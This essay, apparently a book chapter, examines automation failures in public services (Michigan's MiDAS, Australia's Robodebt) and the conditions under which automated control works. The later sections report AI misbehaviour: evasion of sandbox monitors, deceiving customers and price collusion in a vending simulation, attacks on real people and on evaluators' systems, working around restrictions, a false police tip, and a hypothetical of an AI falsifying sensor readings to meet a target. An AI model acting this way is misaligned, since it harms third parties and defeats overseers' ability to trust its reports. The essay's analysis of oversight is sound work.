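*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on what a computer proposes and to discount evidence against it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 flight experiment in which people followed automated recommendations that they wouldn't have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was there. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI, despite their training and although they could presumably have ignored it.

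The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labeling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when they had a more favorable view of AI, or when correcting it took extra work. A city can reduce that extra work. If approving a plan takes one click and rejecting it takes a page of explanation, staff will probably approve some plans they doubt.

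*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments in which people judged the output of an AI that they knew was usually, but not always, right. It concludes that giving such people useful help is difficult. Someone overseeing an AI operator is normally in the same position, because a city is unlikely to install an AI that is usually wrong.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that found none. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a stranger would commit another crime. The four studies that found no bias all used experts on tasks that suited their work. When studies of experts doing realistic tasks did find bias, it was much weaker.

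So an experienced water engineer may be less likely to accept bad advice than someone paid a few cents per answer. But there are only a few such studies, and an expert who pays attention during an experiment may stop paying attention after 5,000 good recommendations in a row. Even a careful expert can't detect some mistakes at the time of review. For example, Boston's engineers approved every signal change that they later reversed.

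When an AI operator rarely makes errors, staff may also reject more good proposals than bad ones. Suppose the AI proposes 1,000 actions a day and 20 of them are bad. If staff catch 80 percent of the bad ones and wrongly reject 5 percent of the good ones, they reject 16 bad proposals and 49 good ones, so about three out of four rejections are mistakes. If managers track unnecessary rejections, staff will learn to reject less, and more bad proposals will get through.

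Careful review also takes a lot of time. At five minutes each, 1,000 proposals take 83 hours, more than ten people can do in an eight-hour day. To finish in a day, a city with two reviewers has to give each proposal less than one minute, check only some of them, or delegate more.

### When required review makes things worse

Laws such as the European Union's AI Act now require human oversight of some AI systems. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies can do harm by providing false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the person who checks each decision. That person is also convenient to blame if something goes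 wrong.

Green had tested part of this in a 2019 experiment with Yiling Chen. They gave people information about criminal defendants, with or without an algorithm's risk score, and asked them to assess the defendants. The participants were poor at judging the accuracy of both the score and their own assessments. They were online workers, not judges, so the experiment is weaker evidence about professionals. But the argument about legitimacy applies whenever an agency gets credit for a check without showing that it works, whatever the size of the bias.

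London's ambulance service is a partial example. Allocators were at their desks throughout October 26, and the service could have said that trained people were supervising the computer. But they couldn't do so effectively because managers had taken away their paper records and their contact with the radio operators.

The same case supports the reply to Green that good design can make oversight work. The allocators had corrected many of the computer's errors for months before the change, and the service recovered once they could do so again. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) makes the general case, based on workshops and research on job design. It argues that better screens can help people understand an AI's output, and that too little attention has gone to overseers' tasks and working conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also proposes a framework for making oversight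 effective.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* prioritizes organization over screens, which fits the historical cases better than the reverse. A clearer display might have helped BART's attendants, but Ohio's control room needed a call from the computer staff, and a better screen would have done little to help Waymo's remote staff handle 760 extra requests an hour.

Green and his critics disagree less than they seem to, because he also wanted agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works before relying on it. They mainly disagree about what should happen until that evidence exists. Requiring a city to prove first that its reviewers catch errors will delay some useful systems, but letting it promise to improve the review later puts residents at risk while it learns. Requiring proof first makes more sense for systems that can do serious harm within minutes,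 such as one that controls the chemicals added to drinking water. A city can be less strict about a tool that suggests small changes to traffic signals, as long as engineers measure the results and can reverse the changes.

A city can get the evidence fairly simply by mixing known bad proposals with good ones in a simulator and counting how many of the bad ones its staff catch. It needs many bad proposals to estimate the catch rate precisely. If staff catch 9 out of 10, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 percent to nearly 100, but if they catch 90 out of 100, it is probably between 82 and 95 percent. The city should not run the test on the live system, because Bainbridge warned that staff stop trusting a system if someone deliberately makes it fail more often. The test should also recreate a bad day, with a long queue, a missing screen and an alarm that doesn't ring.

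## Who answers for automated mistakes: benefit systems in Michigan and Australia

London's allocators and Waymo's remote staff were on duty when their systems failed, but two benefit systems of the 2010s ran for years with little or no human review of individual decisions. Michigan used software to issue fraud findings against people claiming unemployment benefits. Australia used software to calculate welfare debts under a scheme now known as Robodebt.

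The Michigan and Australian benefit systems acted on people's money in the government's name, though neither ran infrastructure such as pumps or traffic signals. They left a fuller record than most city systems because courts and inquiries later worked out who had decided what. That record shows how a government can make hundreds of thousands of false claims against people without any official having to defend one.

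### How a mismatch became fraud in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The program compared benefit claims with wage figures from employers. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the program could record a finding of fraud without any staff member looking at the case.

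Many mismatches arose because benefit depends on what a person earns each week, but the agency estimated weekly earnings by dividing quarterly wage totals by 13. Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefit for the other nine. The average is $400 a week, so she appears to have hidden $3,600 in wages while on benefit, even though her employer's total and her own reports are both correct.

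The questionnaire did little to correct this. The Michigan League for Public Policy, a research and advocacy group, describes it as "guilty until proven innocent" and says that some questions could lead people to incriminate themselves. Failing to answer it was also poor evidence of fraud. Suppose 1,000 claimants have a mismatch and 100 of them hid wages. If 40 percent of both the honest and the dishonest claimants don't answer, the program finds 400 cases of fraud, 360 of them false.

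### The state's review of its own findings

The program flagged 53,633 cases as fraud before the agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency rechecked 22,427 of those cases and concluded that 20,965, or 93 percent, were not fraud.

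The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 findings in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had checked roughly half and reversed 47.5 percent of those. In 72 percent of the reversals, it had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice that the U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency could now uphold such a finding only if the employer supplied weekly figures, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that employers often didn't cooperate. The agency had expected claimants to disprove these findings within ten days, even though it often lacked the evidence to support them.

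When the agency finished its review in August 2017, it had examined more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000, or 70 percent, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) gives a reversal rate of 85 percent, which doesn't match those counts.

Michigan could charge a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefit, so a person wrongly found to have fraudulently collected $2,000 could face a demand for $10,000, plus interest. The Michigan League for Public Policy calls the state's fraud penalties the highest in the country. The agency seized wages and tax refunds to collect the money, and some people faced criminal charges.

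### Nine years to a settlement

Claimants sued in 2015 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. When the agency reached an agreement in a separate lawsuit in 2017, it promised clearer forms and said it would keep delaying collection while people appealed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017).

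The state kept fighting the *Bauserman* claim for money. Dana Nessel called the agency's conduct "egregious" while running for attorney general in 2018, but after winning she took the case to the Michigan Supreme Court, Michigan Public (2022) reports. She lost in the summer of 2022 and agreed that October to a $20 million settlement. The Court of Claims gave final approval on January 29, 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

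The settlement covered about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). They were to receive more than they had lost, but they were a small share of the people whose fraud findings the state had reversed. MiDAS had also searched claims up to six years older than the system. Jennifer Lord, the lawyer who filed the suit, worried that people with those older claims might have no remedy, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*.

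Michigan still needed a way to find real fraud. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the same agency paid billions of dollars to fraudsters, Bridge Michigan reports. The state also decided to spend $78 million to replace MiDAS, nearly four times the cost of the settlement.

### Income averaging in Australia

Australia made the same arithmetical mistake in a much larger program, Robodebt. The welfare benefits that Centrelink pays each fortnight depend on what people earn in that fortnight, but the tax office had only totals for longer periods. From July 2015 to November 2019, Robodebt divided those totals evenly among the fortnights, a method called *income averaging*, and compared the results with what people had reported.

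Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses his job and spends the other half on benefit, earning nothing. Averaging his A$26,000 over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 he spent on benefit.

Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The man had no income while he was on benefit, so he correctly received A$500. The program treats him as if he had earned A$1,000 a fortnight, which would have entitled him to only A$50. It therefore calculates that Centrelink overpaid him by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, even though he owes nothing.

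Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the later inquiry, points out on Austaxpolicy that students are especially likely to have uneven earnings within a tax year, because the academic and tax years start at different times. The tax office's totals could be accurate and still be the wrong data for the decision, because they didn't show when people had earned the money.

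The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney (2026) counts 526,000 people and 794,000 debts, based on the inquiry's report.

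### The warnings

Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. The Department of Human Services designed and ran it, while the Department of Social Services handled benefit policy and law. Long before the government gave up averaging, officials in both departments had reason to doubt that it was lawful.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not fit the law | Human Services kept developing the plan |
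| February 2015 | A briefing told ministers that the plan would need new legislation | The proposal prepared for the Cabinet in March said it needed none |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme | A senior official misled him, and the scheme continued |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members rejected averaging as proof of a debt | The government kept using it |
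| 2018 | The head of Human Services raised doubts about lawfulness with the department's chief lawyer | The scheme continued for another year |
| November 2019 | The government accepted in the Federal Court that it had no legal basis for a debt that rested on averaging | It stopped the practice |

In 2020 the Australian government decided to cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologized, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA.

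### Six years of finding out who knew

The first class action settled in 2021 for about A$112 million. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judge, Murphy (2021), called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

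He based his view on the documents the claimants' lawyers had been able to get. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an inquiry with powers to compel evidence, began work the next year and made thousands more public. It still lacked direct evidence about some events and had to reconstruct them from emails and briefings, according to its own summary. In July 2023 it reported that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it in early 2017.

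The commission's findings about Morrison concerned his time as minister for social services. He signed the February 2015 briefing, which described averaging and said the law would have to change. A few weeks later, the proposal for the Cabinet left averaging out and said, falsely, that the government would assess income as before. The commission found that Morrison allowed the Cabinet to be misled because he "chose not to inquire" about the reversal. He has rejected its findings against him.

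The new documents also allowed the claimants to reopen their settlement. The claimants now alleged misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or recklessly ignored the possibility, and were at least reckless about the harm. Beach considered this case particularly strong for the period after 2017, but the parties settled again and it never went to trial.

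The National Anti-Corruption Commission separately considered Morrison and five officials whom the royal commission had referred to it. In June 2024 it decided not to investigate, saying that an investigation would add little of public value. Robertson (2025) reviewed that decision for the official who oversees the commission, in *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*. An investigation opened in April 2025.

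The National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation ended in March 2026 with findings of serious corrupt conduct against two officials. The commission found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services staff while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison. The *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that the commission referred nobody to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence. Key admissions from the investigation could not be used in a criminal court.

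In June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. People who paid toward a false debt can take a fixed A$1,750 or apply for more by documenting their losses. Relatives can claim in some cases where a debt contributed to someone's death. Beach expected the last payments by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That roughly equals the canceled and refunded debts plus the two settlements, so much of it is money the government was never owed. The settlements alone come to about A$660 million, for a scheme that was part of a package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

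### How responsibility disappeared

A creditor normally has to show that someone owes money. Robodebt reversed this by asking recipients to explain the difference between the two income figures and charging them a debt if they didn't. The agency didn't need anyone who could explain the debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that gave no reasons or telephone number, and demands for old payslips. Some debts went back to 2010–11, so a casual worker might need records from a café that had since closed.

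People who appealed to a tribunal could win, but winning did little for anyone else. Carney, who ruled against averaging as a tribunal member in 2017, writes that the government "gamed" tribunal review to avoid accountability. It could accept a loss at the tribunal's first level, drop that one debt and keep collecting the rest. First-level rulings stayed private, whereas a government appeal might have led to a published ruling against the whole method.

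The government had a strong incentive to concede appeals quietly. Suppose a government has raised 100,000 debts averaging A$4,000, and 1 percent of the people appeal and win. Conceding every case costs it A$4 million, while losing one case at a higher level puts all A$400 million at risk. In control-loop terms, the tribunal was a working sensor, but nobody had connected it to the system that raised the debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-level rulings and ensuring that senior officials see them.

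The commission also found that a department could leave unwelcome legal advice in draft, and no one had to act on a draft. It wanted departments to finish such advice within three months or write down why they hadn't.

Responsibility was also divided between organizations. Human Services could say that the law was Social Services' concern, while Social Services relied on Human Services for an honest account of the method. Withnell's deception worked because of this division. The government also hired private companies to collect some debts, so people could end up arguing with a collector that had not calculated the amount.

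In Michigan, early public statements blamed "computer glitches", according to the Michigan League for Public Policy. Government Technology reports that a contractor, CSG, said in 2014 that older cases were adding to the workload partly because they used data converted from an earlier system. When an agency blames the software, its supplier can reply that it built what the agency ordered. That reply would have been partly justified here, since the agency's own review traced most of the reversals to the agency's practice of averaging wages. But a supplier that knows what its program is for can also be expected to ask whether the rule makes sense. Unless the contract makes someone responsible for testing the rule, each side can blame the other with some justification.

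Ministers relied on assurances from officials, which is usually sensible because no minister can check every formula. Morrison told the royal commission that he set the direction and then expected public servants to deliver. But he had already seen the warning about legislation, and an assurance is less reliable when the people giving it know which answer the minister wants. He had publicly promised to be a "welfare cop", and the commission described pressure to find savings passing down through both departments.

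### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

The economist Dan Davies's *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) draws on the ideas of Stafford Beer, Cybersyn's designer. Davies uses the term *accountability sink* for an arrangement that separates a decision from anyone who could answer for it, so that complaints don't reach anyone who can change it. For example, a Centrelink employee may be telling the truth when she tells a caller that the computer worked out the debt and that she can't change it.

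The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for almost the opposite problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure they could do little to prevent, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. If Centrelink had disciplined the employee for the caller's false debt, she would have been in a moral crumple zone.

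Without improving its decisions, an agency can turn an accountability sink, which leaves nobody to blame, into a moral crumple zone, which puts the blame on the wrong person. Suppose Michigan had answered its critics by hiring ten clerks to approve 5,000 fraud findings a day. Each clerk would have less than a minute per case, too little for a real check, but could be blamed for every false finding they approved.

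Withnell and Wilson don't fit Elish's description, because the Anti-Corruption Commission found that each had deliberately misled others, which was within their control. But their conduct accounts for only two episodes in a scheme that lasted more than four years. Other people approved, ran and defended the scheme, some of them after the tribunal had begun to reject its method.

Accountability sinks can also have legitimate uses. A fixed rule protects staff from bribes and from bullying by claimants, because staff can truthfully say that they have no discretion. The rule then needs a named official who has the power to change it and must explain it when it goes wrong. Neither the Centrelink employee nor the clerk could fill that role.

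### Did automation cause the harm?

There is a good case that the policy behind Robodebt was at fault, rather than the algorithm many people have blamed. Murphy formally declared that a debt was invalid if it rested only on averaged tax data, without other evidence of steady earnings. The declaration didn't mention automation, so a clerk who raised debts by hand on the same basis would also have broken the law.

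Centrelink also used an older method, *income apportionment*, when payslips didn't line up with its fortnightly reporting periods. This spread earnings over days that people hadn't worked, which typically made them appear to have been overpaid. Centrelink stopped using the method in 2020, and the Ombudsman found it unlawful three years later, according to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025). The two methods are comparable, although Social Services has tried to distinguish them. Michigan's figures support the same argument, since nearly half of the rechecked findings that involved staff were also wrong.

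Michigan's software was consistent with what the people in charge wanted. Two years before MiDAS, the state had passed laws restricting eligibility. The share of unemployed people who received benefits later fell from 40 percent to 27 percent, which Steve Gray, a later director of the agency, said was "baked into the system" (Bridge Michigan). Gray had exposed the false findings as an advocate for claimants, so he wasn't a neutral observer. The eligibility laws would have lowered the share on their own, so the fall doesn't measure the software's effect.

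Automation made the harm much larger. By late 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* says the department had previously carried out about that many checks in a year. At the old pace, it would have made fewer than 90,000 checks over the life of the scheme, so it could not have raised false debts against more than 90,000 people even if every check had used income averaging. Robodebt raised them against more than 400,000.

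Automation also removed the people most likely to notice the mistake. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) reports that the royal commission found no meaningful human involvement in calculating the debts or notifying people of them. An employee who phoned an employer about one suspicious case might have learned that the man worked only until December. Carney gives the best account of what the computer contributed, describing Robodebt as little more than an existing data-matching process without the human investigation. The averaging was simple arithmetic, and the savings came from no longer paying people to check it.

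In Michigan, 93 percent of fully automatic fraud findings were wrong, compared with 47.5 percent of those with some human involvement. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference doesn't prove that their involvement reduced errors. Even if it did halve the error rate, staff still made thousands of false accusations by following a bad rule.

If Australia's parliament had changed the law to permit averaging, the man in the example would still have faced a demand for A$5,850, and he would have had a weaker case in court. Carney imagines a future program identical to Robodebt except that it is lawful, and doubts that the old system of checks would have ended it without a change of government. He thinks later reforms have restored good ways to correct individual mistakes but done too little to make an agency fix the same mistake for everyone else.

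## Which lessons carry over to AI

The historical failures alone don't prove that bad goals, bad data or missing overrides caused the damage. If systems that ran well for years had the same weaknesses, something else must explain why the others failed. South Bend's sewers, Britain's traffic signals and Google's data centers are useful comparisons because a computer acts on real equipment in all three, and somebody measured the results.

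### Sewers that share a pipe

South Bend, an Indiana city of 101,000 people, has sewers that carry rainwater and sewage together. In heavy rain, the large pipe that leads to the treatment plant fills up and the excess spills into the St. Joseph River. In 2012 the city, where a quarter of residents lived in poverty, agreed to fix this under a plan that would have cost $863 million, or more than $1 billion with financing.

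Neighborhood sewers join the large pipe at 35 places. Rain seldom falls evenly over 42 square miles, so some of these sewers can be about to spill while others have room. Software that began as research at the University of Notre Dame moves valves to give more of the large pipe's capacity to the sewers closest to spilling.

Suppose two sewers share a pipe that carries 10 million gallons an hour, and each gets half. A storm sends 8 million gallons an hour into one sewer and 2 million into the other. The first spills 3 million gallons an hour while the second leaves 3 million of its share unused. If the valves change the shares to 8 million and 2 million, nothing spills. But if each sewer receives 8 million, 6 million spill however the valves are set.

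*Smart Sewer Systems and Smart Data Infrastructure* (2021), a webinar by the US Environmental Protection Agency, includes the city's own yearly measurements, presented by Kieran Fahey. The sewers spilled 2,054 million gallons in 2008 and 338 million in 2020, with almost the same rainfall. Spills per inch of rain fell 84 percent, from 42.8 million gallons to 6.9 million. Average levels of *E. coli*, a bacterium found in sewage, fell 58 percent between 2011 and 2018.

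The valves caused only part of this improvement. IWA, the International Water Association, dates the system's start to 2012, but by 2011 the spills had already fallen to 21.2 million gallons per inch, a drop that made up 60 percent of the total improvement. The city had installed monitoring before it automated the valves, and the readings helped staff find and remove material that was taking up space in the pipes. The comparison also starts from 2008, the worst year in the series. Still, the rate fell by another two-thirds after 2011, even though several of those years had much more rain.

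Cincinnati's figures also allow a comparison between monitoring alone and monitoring with automatic control. The city's sewer district estimated that live monitoring let four storm facilities capture 15 percent more overflow in 2015. In 2016, after the district added automatic control, the gain was 33 percent.

South Bend's savings are less certain than its spill figures because they depend on what the city would otherwise have built. Fahey's revised plan costs $437 million less than the original, while an EPA summary gives $500 million in avoided construction.

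The sewer system in Louisville, Kentucky, is an example of how to limit the harm when such software fails. Central software has forecast flows across the network since 2006. EPA's *Smart Data Infrastructure for Wet Weather Control and Decision Support* (2018) explains that this software sends targets to small controllers at the gates and pumps, and that the controllers also follow their own rules. A gate should therefore still have rules to follow if the central software sends no targets.

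Philadelphia has a pond with a valve that software closes before a storm and opens afterward. Engineers modeled a software failure that left the valve shut during a 100-year storm, and the pond still held the water. At worst, the software might send too much water to the sewers at the wrong time, but it wouldn't flood the neighborhood.

Ormond Beach, Florida, used similar software before Hurricane Irma in 2017 to pump about 70 acre-feet of water out of a chain of lakes. The storm then added 190 acre-feet. Nearby streets flood when the lakes hold 250, so the early pumping kept the streets dry. A wrong forecast would have done little harm, because the lakes would only have been low for a while. The city spent $200,000 on the system instead of an estimated $8 million on more pumping stations.

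### Traffic signals and cooling systems

Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory developed SCOOT, a system for adjusting traffic signals, in the 1970s. Detectors in the road count approaching vehicles, and the software estimates the queues and adjusts the signal timings by a few seconds at a time. In the laboratory's street trials, delay was about 12 percent lower than with good fixed timings. Each junction keeps its own controller, which prevents conflicting streams of traffic from getting a green light at the same time and can run a fixed plan if the central computer fails.

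In 2016 Google reported on software that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in its data centers, and in 2018 it let the software apply them. Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors and chose the settings that it predicted would use the least energy within safety limits. A controller on site checked the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. Staff could switch off AI control at any time, and the cooling then ran on ordinary rules.

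Google reported average energy savings of about 30 percent in 2018. In 2022, its researchers and Trane, a maker of building equipment, reported savings of about 9 and 13 percent in live trials at two commercial sites. Savings in a city's hospitals and offices would probably be closer to the later figures. The companies measured the savings themselves in both cases.

### What the successful systems have in common

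These systems had narrow goals that few people opposed. South Bend's goal was to keep sewage out of the river, although residents could reasonably argue about who should pay for that. SCOOT's goal is more open to dispute, because it involves the same trade-off between cars and pedestrians as Boston's signals.

Feedback also came quickly. Bad signal timing causes a traffic queue within minutes, and a bad valve setting causes a spill during the same storm.

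Hard limits restricted the software to a few bounded actions. South Bend's program operates 13 gates and valves. It might set all 13 badly, but it can't control anything else. Finally, these services had something simpler to fall back on, such as a local controller, a fixed timetable or staff who could take over.

Each of the failed systems lacked at least one of these conditions. Boston had no agreed goal for its timetable, and Robodebt's operators ignored the feedback from tribunals. The train at Fremont had a simple goal and constant feedback, but no limit that stopped it from following a wrong speed command. London's ambulance service gave up its fallback on the same morning that it turned out to need it.

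Utilities and suppliers volunteer their successes for case studies, so other systems may have met all four conditions and still had disappointing results that went unreported. But the conditions also make sense on engineering grounds, and they don't depend on how capable the software is.

### Were the old computers just too simple?

One could object that most of this history is about weak computers. The pump's controller has no data on hydrants, and Robodebt's program didn't account for students working more in the summer. A modern language model has been trained on text about both. If the council asked it to lower the tank's starting level to 1 meter, it would probably respond with a question about how much water the fire brigade needs.

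This is right for some of the failures. Cybersyn's managers waited days for a calculation that a phone could now do at once, and London's dispatch software had no way to check with a crew whether they had pressed the wrong button.

In other cases, though, the people in charge already knew what the computer system did not account for. RAND's analysts knew that busy fire companies weren't sitting in their stations. Australian ministers were briefed that income averaging would need new legislation. A better computer could have warned them more clearly, but they could have ignored that warning too. In Boston, by contrast, parents wanted incompatible things, so there was no single intention for a computer to identify.

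### What present AI does better

AI can read messy records of the kind Soviet planners could not use. It can also read records of what other AI systems did. The UK government's AI Security Institute used a language model to read the full records of other models' work, including their written reasoning, and label each action that broke the rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the institute's paper, explains that researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases that people had found by hand. The monitor may still miss some violations. A city could use the same approach on contractors' reports, which staff rarely have time to read in full.

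Unlike a pump controller, AI can also refuse a bad instruction. In one set of tests, AISI told models to try to escape a *sandbox*, a sealed computing environment that limits what they can do. A pre-launch version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, given to testers with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64 percent of its runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

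When the model tried to escape from the sandbox with the weakest protection, it got out without setting off an alarm 45 percent of the time. If it refused to try equally often in every sandbox, it escaped undetected in about one in six of all runs in that sandbox. A safeguard that works five times out of six is worth having, but a city wouldn't accept that failure rate in its water supply.

Current AI can also explain its choices in ordinary language, which would have been a great improvement on a Robodebt letter that gave no reasons. But the explanation may not be true. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to breaking the rules when asked, and described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that some models may have misunderstood the rules.

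Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a more serious case. During a security test at AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In reconstructions of the incident, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

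That finding seriously weakens the argument from weak computers. The model could work out what its action would do to people, and it often acted anyway. Anthropic found much the same when it changed a record of one of its own incidents to make it clearer that the setting was real. The company thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but it means the evidence comes from an unusual kind of work and is of little use for estimating how often an AI running a water system would do anything similar.

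### AI agents in charge of a shop

Running a small business is an easier test of whether an AI can be left in charge. In 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, published a simulation called Vending-Bench. The AI starts with $500, pays $2 a day to keep a vending machine in place, orders stock by email and sets the prices. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged about $2,200 over five runs, while a person who tried the same task finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended with less than the starting $500. Models misread delivery dates or lost track of orders, then went off on tangents and never recovered.

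Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month that year. Claude lost money, selling metal cubes for less than it had paid and letting customers talk it into discounts. A later version did better, partly because its designers gave it better records and made it follow fixed procedures before it quoted a price.

By February 2026, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged about $8,000 in a revised version of the simulation. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance after a year. It told a customer that a refund was on its way and then kept the money. In a version with competitors, it arranged with them to keep prices up.

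Stronger models have since replaced these, so the balances are mostly of historical interest. The change in the type of failure is more useful. The first models lost money because they couldn't manage the task, while the later one managed it very well but was given a goal that didn't account for the customers' interests.

### When an AI games its own objective

In the Soviet economy, people gamed the targets and the computers processed whatever the people reported. An AI operator can do the gaming itself.

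AISI looked for rule-breaking in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network. The rules limit which systems the model may attack. Every model in the analysis sometimes broke them without being prompted to cheat, for example by searching the internet for a solution or probing the software that ran the test. More capable models didn't do this more often, and AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter a good deal. This is mildly encouraging, since developers can change the training.

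One test had a configuration error that made it impossible to solve. The model wrote a program, ran it on an outside service and used it to try to get into AISI's own systems, rather than reporting the problem and stopping. An alarm went off, and the attempt did no damage, though AISI says it could have succeeded against weaker security. Soviet factories behaved similarly when given quotas they couldn't meet. A city that gives an AI operator an impossible target may likewise get a report that the target has been met.

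This is easy to do with the water tank. Suppose an AI operator has to keep the reading at 3 meters or more while using as little electricity as possible. If it can also change the sensor's settings, it can add 2 meters to every reading, so the screen shows 3 meters when the tank holds 1. The AI then pumps 400 cubic meters less, which saves 80 minutes of pump time, but the town loses two-thirds of the water it was keeping for emergencies.

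The example is invented, and a program that can only switch the pump on and off couldn't do it. But Anthropic has described experimental cases of agents altering records, hiding a change to software and mislabeling a transcript. The lesson from the Soviet potato fraud was to check reports against something the people who wrote them couldn't alter. When an AI runs the system, the things it can't alter should include the sensors and the logs.

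Cybersecurity tests may exaggerate the problem because they train and reward models for getting past barriers, and a model that has just broken into one system may easily try the next. An AI that schedules pothole crews has less incentive to do this. But it still has a target to meet, and it could mark jobs as finished when they aren't, since that is easier than getting them done.

### Working around a restriction

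On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described several kinds of unwanted action by its Claude models during tests and internal work. The models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects.

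Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't finish a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This is a poor quality in a system that runs a chlorine pump, even though people usually admire it in an employee, because an interlock that stays shut is often the last thing preventing an accident.

The best-known case had a different cause. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking a test that told it to make up and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

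The instructions had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". This was a failure of specification, because the person who wrote the list had anticipated several ways to cause trouble on a website but not this one.

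Listing the only things an AI may do would help more than lengthening a list of what it must not do, because whoever writes the prohibitions has to foresee everything the AI might try. A list of permitted actions can end after 13 gates and valves. This approach is well suited to a city's pumps and signals, but not to an assistant that is supposed to browse the whole internet.

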